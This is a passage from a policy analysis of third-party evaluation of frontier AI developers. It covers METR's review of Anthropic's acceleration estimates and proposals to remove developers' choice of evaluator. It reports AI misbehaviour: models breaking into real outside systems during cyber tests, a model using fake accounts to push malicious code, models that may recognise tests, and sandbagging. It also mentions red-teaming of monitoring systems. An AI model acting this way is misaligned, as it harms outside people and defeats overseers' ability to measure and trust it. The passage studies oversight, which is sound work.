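The published evidence centres on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025 these scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models gave an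 estimate of 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. One researcher said that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave these estimates little weight. Researchers who set up experiments faster may still have to wait for training runs, and the experiments may all fail.

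METR did not ask for or receive access to run the unreleased models, so Anthropic supplied those models' scores. METR's estimate had no equivalent of the rechecks in Gujarat. Nothing suggests that Anthropic altered any scores, but METR might not have noticed if Anthropic had tested newer models under more favourable conditions.

### What Anthropic had already said

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor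 of 2 overall".

METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Both "less than 2" and "roughly 2" are accurate, but METR thought "roughly 2" would have told readers more. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

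Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic crosses it when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic had stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

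| Estimate | Acceleration | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, to July 2026 | Less than 2 | The published argument |
| One indicator in Anthropic's private report | 1.97 | Nothing directly |
| METR's main benchmark analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Scores of released models |
| METR's alternative benchmark analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | Scores of released models |
| METR's analysis including other developers | 1.4 | Scores of released models |
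| METR's overall judgement, October 2026 | About 2 | Only part, since it also uses redacted evidence |

These figures do not prove that Anthropic's public statement was false. METR's overall judgement describes October, not July. It compares October with a period that may have been unusually slow, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. Anthropic's statement also covered only the speed-up caused by AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's estimates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which would leave the August statement literally true. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had published estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 in its documentation for two models.

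The disagreement is therefore mostly about emphasis. METR found that Anthropic had described an ambiguous result in the way that kept it below Anthropic's own threshold, but did not find any false numbers. This fits the pattern of biased judgement, although a cautious scientist with no stake in the result might have chosen the same words.

### What the redactions removed

Anthropic redacted intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much its algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration, but readers cannot examine most of the analysis behind this finding. METR says they have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

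Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and that the rate of progress had not otherwise changed. Adding the internal models' scores makes a lasting acceleration look more likely. With access to those scores, METR could contribute evidence that testers limited to public models could not, but readers have to trust that the scores are right.

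Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Mowshowitz accepts that there would have been no report without some redaction, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

Redactions had mattered less in METR's earlier work. METR staff member Sato said they had no effect on the conclusions of its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. In its early 2026 review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR noted any redacted information that was important to its conclusions. One plausible reason for the change is that evaluators with deeper access rely more on evidence that a company wants to keep secret. If so, deeper access will make evaluators' conclusions more accurate but harder for others to check.

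Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and improving its models' abilities. METR had not reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding. But the public would like to know the answer, and readers learned of the missing check only because METR disclosed it.

### Right answer, weak argument

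METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusion about a risk while criticising the evidence for it. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. To support this estimate, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit some kinds of harm.

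Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. The reviewers were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

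The reason for agreeing that the risk is low matters as much as the agreement. If safeguards are keeping the risk low, it may stay low when the company builds a stronger model, but if the models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion becomes less reliable with each improvement. METR's other assessment suggests that Anthropic's models are improving unusually fast.

METR agreed to this light review before Anthropic promised evaluators deeper access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and they did not change any conclusions while Anthropic reviewed their draft.

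An earlier case produced a clearer correction. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) found that the company had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. Anthropic shared a revised version of the report with METR, which expected the public version to change in a similar way.

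### Problems that companies had missed

Outside evaluators have learned new facts mainly when they tested a company's systems or asked for its records. In March 2026, METR attacked Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research also found several. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

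A company can also discover problems while preparing records for an outside evaluator. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff might have found the missing set eventually, but gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator gave them a reason to look at the records again.

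The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a fifth incident itself. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. The institute published its findings on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside a second report from the institute.

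Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic would benefit commercially if training were the reason. The institute also had a stake in how people understood the incident, because it had deliberately given the model internet access, a standard practice it has since stopped.

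Companies sometimes report against their own interest. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's August report disclosed an 11-month gap in its safeguards against helping with biological weapons, when its filters did not run on millions of contractors' conversations. A company that wanted only to look good could have left this out, so the disclosure is a reason not to assume that everything a developer publishes about itself is biased.

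### Whether companies act on the findings

The largest study of what happens after an outside evaluation is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 separate findings about advanced models.

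The researchers classified 211 findings as adverse, meaning they were based on tests of an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a hazard under the developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, they searched for a specific and proportionate public response that the company had explicitly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found none for 154, or 86%.

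The share of serious findings that companies ignored could be much lower than 86%, because a developer that quietly fixed a problem, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. Companies have reasons to do both, since admitting a flaw could help attackers or people suing them. The study also has no comparison group. If companies publicly document an equally small share of responses to their own staff's findings, the problem would be poor disclosure in general rather than disregard for outsiders.

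Governments also rarely forced a response. The team found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. Honest audits in Gujarat probably reduced pollution because the regulator punished the worst plants. AI evaluators report to a public that usually cannot punish companies, so more accurate findings may have less effect on companies' behaviour.

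### Two benchmark disputes from 2025

Evaluators began to disclose their funding and redactions more carefully after disputes over benchmarks. One dispute involved FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very difficult unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI had created. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions.

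Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing that role until around the time of the o3 announcement, and accepted that it should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch began withholding the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI to check whether OpenAI's models did suspiciously well on the others.

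In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and measured a score of about 10%. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had used more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. But only OpenAI had measured the 25% score that made the headlines, and nobody outside the company could repeat that test.

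The second dispute concerned Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, reported that a few large developers could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Cohere competes with these developers, so the researchers also had an interest in how the models were ranked.

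If 27 versions are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, by luck alone. The operators replied that any developer could test versions privately, and that a released model's score came from new votes. New votes would remove the error due to luck, but not an advantage from choosing the version whose style voters liked best or from learning voters' tastes through repeated tests.

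Meta advertised a near-top leaderboard ranking for Llama 4 that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download later ranked far lower. The leaderboard's operators said Meta had not followed their policy as they intended it, and they tightened the rules.

Some of this has improved. AEF-1's general disclosure rule should now cover funding like OpenAI's. METR's assessment of Anthropic included models the company never released, which makes it harder for a developer to create a trend by publishing only its best results. But conflicts of interest remain. Chatbot Arena's operators have since set up a company that sells evaluations to AI developers, so some of the developers Chatbot Arena ranks are now that company's customers. Benchmarks have also become less useful. METR reports that the ones Anthropic uses are increasingly saturated, meaning the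 best models already score close to the maximum.

### Why agreement proves so little

METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusions about risk in all three of these reviews. This agreement alone does not establish that Anthropic's reports are accurate, or that METR has been captured, meaning that it has come to share the interests or outlook of the people it reviews.

Suppose a company claims a risk is low and is right 90% of the time. An independent evaluator accepts 95% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, so it agrees with the company 88.5% of the time. A fully captured evaluator always agrees. If a reader initially thinks the evaluator is equally likely to be independent or captured, one agreement raises the chance of capture from 50% to only 53%, and five in a row raise it to only about 65%.

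Agreement is also weak evidence that the claim is true. In the same example, one agreement lowers the chance that the risk is high from 10% to about 7%. The chance would fall to about 3% if the reader knew the evaluator was independent, and would stay at 10% if the reader knew it was captured. A single disagreement is much more informative, since a fully captured evaluator would never disagree.

METR's criticisms are therefore evidence against complete capture. It wrote that Anthropic had understated its acceleration and had plausibly crossed a threshold, and it pointed out the redactions. But partial capture would be harder to detect, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back could criticise a company's methods freely and still accept the conclusion that matters most to the company. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

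Working inside a company may add to this pressure. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, worries that embedded evaluators will make friends at staff drinks and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. In King's experiment, friendly contact made auditors more trusting, which supports the concern, but nobody has measured the effect on AI evaluators.

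An evaluator with no wish to please the company can still repeat its mistakes, especially when both use the same data. METR calculated the 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures, so it does not independently confirm Anthropic's estimate of just below 2. Evaluators' worries about AI could also bias them towards alarm, but Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they expected.

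The record is also too small and too selective to settle the question. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and it did all of them. Anthropic volunteered for the reviews, and a company with more to hide might not have. Nobody has assigned similar AI companies to dependent and independent evaluators and compared the reports, as researchers did with industrial plants in Gujarat. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that would best show whether METR judged the company correctly.

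## Proposals to take the choice and payment of evaluators away from AI developers

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic volunteered for the review, and OpenAI chose all four of its embedded assessors. Several proposals would have someone other than the developer choose evaluators, and some would also stop developers from paying them directly.

In the earlier example, a company wants to launch a model in two weeks, and its evaluator judges four of the model's 200 answers dangerous. The proposals differ on who would choose this evaluator, where its funding would come from, who could dismiss it, and what would happen to the launch.

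### A profession of AI auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession similar to company auditing. Private auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by depth. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, the best of current practice, for leading developers in general. For the most advanced, they recommend moving soon to level 2, which requires more confidential information and less reliance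 on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. In the example, a level 1 auditor could confirm that four answers were dangerous, but only a level 4 auditor could be confident that the company had not hidden two other series of tests.

The company would still normally hire and pay its auditor. To limit the resulting bias, auditors would have to disclose financial ties, standard contracts would prevent opinion shopping, and people would have to wait before moving between the industry and audit firms. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects American audit firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

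*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar and colleagues, supports barring people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it. Limiting an evaluator's dependence on one client's fees is harder. A rule that no client may supply more than 15% of an evaluator's income would require each evaluator to have at least seven clients, and there are hardly that many leading developers.

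Some of the proposal's supporters have a stake in it. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that the AI Underwriting Company also helps fund Brundage's institute, as do some current and former employees of AI companies. Evaluators and insurers could gain business if audits became standard, though this gives them no obvious reason to want lenient ones.

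### Licensed verifiers and a common fund

Another proposal is for governments to license *independent verification organisations*. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version in which the government sets safety standards and licensed organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them. Developers who opt in get a trusted certificate and more legal certainty.

Under the usual version of this plan, the company in the example would pick a verifier from the licensed list and pay it. Licensing can exclude incompetent or openly conflicted verifiers, but it does little to prevent opinion shopping, which works even when every reviewer is honest and competent.

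Kalkar and colleagues propose that the law require developers to pay fees into a common fund, and that a separate administrator assign and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would bid for the work by submitting a plan. A committee would check their expertise, security and conflicts of interest, and compare prices only among those that passed. The developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement.

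The evaluator would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. After the finding about the four dangerous answers, the company could correct the model and have it retested, or take a technical dispute to a second panel of evaluators. The fund would set aside money for such checks, and neither the company nor the original evaluator could veto them. A regulator or court would decide what the finding meant for the launch. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company could not secure a pass by withholding its two bad series of tests.

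American drug companies already pay fees towards the regulator's review of their products, under a 1992 law. A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum organising the first contributions. But developers could stop contributing. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years, but the board still relies on Meta for future funding.

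### A federal clearinghouse

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Companies that opted in would pay the fees and accept the auditor they were assigned.

Because joining is optional, the clearinghouse could start with a few willing companies, but a developer with more to hide could stay out, and a member that disliked its auditor could leave. It would therefore work better if leaving were expensive. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits part of government purchasing rules, and according to Fortune, Brundage also expects large business customers to demand them. A developer that left would then lose sales.

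### Making insurers carry the risk

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, argues that licensing leaves a conflict of interest in place because developers would typically select and pay their verifiers. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money.

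In the earlier example, the company went ahead with a launch worth $40 million despite a 10% chance of $1 billion in damage, because it would pay only a tenth of the damage. Suppose it would pay only that much because it would then go bankrupt. If the law required insurance for the other $900 million, an insurer would charge at least $90 million, which is more than launching early was worth.

This depends heavily on how much insurance the law requires. With only $200 million of cover, the premium would be about $20 million, and the company's own expected loss would still be about $10 million, so it would launch. Insurance also does not address harm for which the company is not legally liable.

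An insurer has to pay whether it misjudged the risk deliberately or by honest mistake. This is an advantage over ordinary penalties, which often require proof of what a reviewer was thinking. An insurer that covers several developers may also invest in safety research that no single developer would fund. The Institute for Law and AI compares this to fire insurance, where making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, and an insurer that covers the whole street gains from all of that protection.

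But insurers compete for clients too, and catastrophes are rare. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic claim is 1%, an insurer that charges too little has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. Its managers could earn bonuses for winning business throughout that time. Unless the law forbade it, a developer could also set up its own insurance company and so regain control over the choice of evaluator.

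CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers cannot see which models their clients run or whether the promised safety controls exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such things. CSIS therefore recommends that licensed verifiers supply insurers with this information. The two proposals could work together if the insurer picked the verifier, but the original conflict of interest would return if the insurer accepted a certificate from a verifier the developer had picked.

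### Evaluation by governments

A government can also run the evaluation itself. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission's detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

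These rules give evaluators much stronger rights than any of the published agreements with AI companies. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), as well as all the access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing. The company may object in writing to an expert, but only the Commission can end the expert's appointment.

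The rules on experts' independence are less strict. The Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, but these ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. Experts must declare their interests, which the draft had not required. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, pointed out that the EU's medicines agency excludes experts who worked for the drug industry in the previous three years, and proposed that experts wait 12 months after an evaluation before taking a job with an AI provider. The final article on independence contains no such waiting period, so an expert could still evaluate a company while hoping to work there.

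If the Commission's experts found the four dangerous answers, it could start proceedings that might lead to a fine. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company broke the law. But the Act does not require the Commission to evaluate every model before release, so the model would probably launch in two weeks, before any experts arrived.

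Governments have their own interests. A government might want a national company to win, or want to punish a company that had criticised it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that two Supreme Court decisions will erode neutral oversight by US agencies. *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The Federation concludes that private auditors should do the evaluations under federal oversight. This only partly avoids the problem, because a president who could influence the clearinghouse could influence which auditors it accredits.

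| Design | Who picks the evaluator | Where the money comes from | Who can dismiss the evaluator | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional auditing | Company, under standard terms | Company, until someone develops an alternative | Company, and an oversight body can withdraw accreditation | Company's board and sometimes a regulator see the full report |
| Licensed verifiers, usual version | Company, from a licensed list | Company | Company, and the state can withdraw the licence | Company may not get its certificate |
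| Licensed verifiers with a common fund | Fund administrator | Compulsory fees | Oversight body | Company corrects or disputes it, then a regulator or court decides |
| Federal clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Fees from companies that opt in | Clearinghouse, through accreditation | Not among the four main recommendations |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, if the law gives it the choice | Company, through its premium | Insurer | Higher premium or no cover |
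| European Commission's own evaluation | Commission | Commission | Commission | Possible fine, or a temporary ban in urgent cases |

### What the law requires now

Most current rules let developers choose their evaluators. In the EU, the main text is the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI). Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission says that developers of the most advanced models can rely on the code's safety chapter to comply with the AI Act.

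Signatories promise to have independent external evaluators test such models, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. They may also proceed without external evaluators if they searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A public call open for 20 business days counts as a search. A company that wanted to avoid review could offer unattractive terms and then report that nobody suitable had accepted.

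The code defines an independent evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company, but sets no numerical limit on income from that company. A firm that earned all its income from one developer would surely fail this test, but it is less clear whether a firm that earned a quarter of its income from one developer should fail too.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, is trying to make the definition more precise. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that participants responded positively but wanted clearer criteria for financial and management independence. According to the Commission's *Call for participants*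 (2026), the plan covers evaluators that companies hire, not the Commission's own experts. A published score would help readers judge an evaluator, but a company could still hire the most lenient evaluator with a good score.

Illinois has gone furthest among American states. From 2028 at the earliest, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance with the state's AI safety law every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days. But the developer still picks the auditor. The audit covers compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls, so an auditor might confirm that the company followed its procedures without judging the 200 answers.

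California's new law regulates evaluators without requiring anyone to use them. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that it became law on 9 September, although the AI Frontiers essay says the bill failed. Organisations can apply for an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. According to CIO Dive, a companion law creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five approved verifiers, whose findings could help a company defend itself in court. This possible defence gives developers a reason to volunteer, but also to prefer a verifier likely to approve them.

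In the US Congress, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would require the largest developers to have a federally licensed verifier assess them every six months. The developers would again select and pay the verifier. Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute and did not require developers to hire outside evaluators.

### Too few evaluators and too little time

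All of these designs need more evaluators than now exist. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified people, many of whom share workplaces, friends and views about AI with the developers' staff. Suppose four organisations can competently test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and two are ruled out because they recently worked for the model's developer. A random draw would then choose between the other two, and the oversight body would hesitate to dismiss either for poor work.

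Uuk suggests a temporary compromise for the Commission's experts. Until August 2028, they could come straight from AI companies if they cut all current ties. After that, stricter rules on past ties would apply. This would let the field grow, though some evaluators would at first judge the work of recent colleagues. Uuk also wants experts to publish their interests from the previous three years, so these ties would at least be public.

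Independent review could also delay launches. The EU code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. A search of 20 business days followed by an evaluation of the same length would take eight weeks, about as long as the average gap between a leading developer's model releases. The company in the example would miss its two-week deadline. An administrator could avoid much of this delay by assigning an evaluator months ahead, before anyone knew how the model would perform. That would also prevent the company from timing its request to suit itself.

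Security is a stronger objection to frequent random assignment. If a developer gets a different evaluator each year, five organisations will have seen its secrets after five years. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body vet evaluators' security, keep sensitive data in controlled environments, and remove the designation of any organisation that mishandles it. A lottery could also assign one evaluator for a fixed term of several years with no renewal. Fewer outsiders would learn the secrets, and the evaluator could not earn another term by pleasing the company.

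Evaluation fees would probably be small compared with a leading developer's spending but could burden a small company, so Kalkar and colleagues suggest a sliding scale. Setting up the institutions may cost more than the fees, since the group's design needs an oversight body, a fund administrator, certifiers and organisations that test the evaluation methods. Most of these do not exist or have no authority over AI evaluators.

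Central assignment also means that a developer, which now has to win over one evaluator at a time, could instead try to influence the body that assigns them all. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude companies and evaluators from governing the fund, give committee members fixed terms, and have the fund's accounts independently audited every year. A public lottery would offer further protection, because an administrator who draws names at random cannot be bribed to pick a particular evaluator. But the administrator or a licensing body would still decide whose names went into the draw, so that list and the reasons for each exclusion should be public too.

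### How far the evidence from Gujarat applies

The field evidence best supports the common fund and the clearinghouse, because both take the choice and payment of the evaluator away from the company. In Gujarat, doing this sharply reduced false reports when combined with independent rechecks, and random assignment of auditors to Italian towns improved the towns' finances. There is less support for professional auditing or ordinary licensing, which leave both decisions with the company. No comparable field trial has tested insurance.

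Both the fund and the clearinghouse differ from Gujarat's system. Kalkar and colleagues would let a committee choose on merit, or rotate the work among qualified evaluators. Merit matters more for AI than for pollution, since not every competent evaluator can test for every danger. But a committee with wide discretion could come to favour evaluators that cause little trouble. Drawing lots among evaluators that meet a published standard for the task would stay closer to what the field studies tested.

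The comparison is weakest on rechecks. Unlike a team remeasuring a chimney, a second team of AI evaluators could rerun the 200 requests and honestly disagree with the first team about the result. The oversight body that Kalkar and colleagues propose would check a random sample of evaluations and could order more testing at the evaluator's expense. These checks would detect missing work more reliably than they would detect biased judgement.

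They also propose secretly including simulated cases in evaluators' routine work, as some forensic laboratories do. Suppose the oversight body mixes in ten answers that experts agree are dangerous. An evaluator that overlooks 30% of such answers has about a 3% chance of catching all ten. But this method works only for answers on which experts agree, and bias can most easily affect judgments where they disagree.

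Unlike smoke, AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test. Uuk cites METR's warning that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance by the model. Even a careful evaluator with no ties to the developer could therefore get the wrong answer. The deep access that the Commission can demand should help with this more than changing who pays the evaluator would.

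Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, enough to compare the old system with the new one. There are too few leading AI developers for a similar trial, but a regulator could randomise individual model releases instead. If six developers each released a model every two months, the regulator could assign evaluators to half of the year's 36 releases and let the developers choose for the other half. Releases by the same developer would resemble each other, so even this trial might detect only a large difference.

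The Illinois law's penalties are also much weaker than the plant closures that Gujarat's regulator could order. According to Carahsoft, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The fine is for breaking the law, so finding four dangerous answers would not necessarily trigger it. Even if it did, a company that stood to gain $40 million from an early launch could easily pay it.
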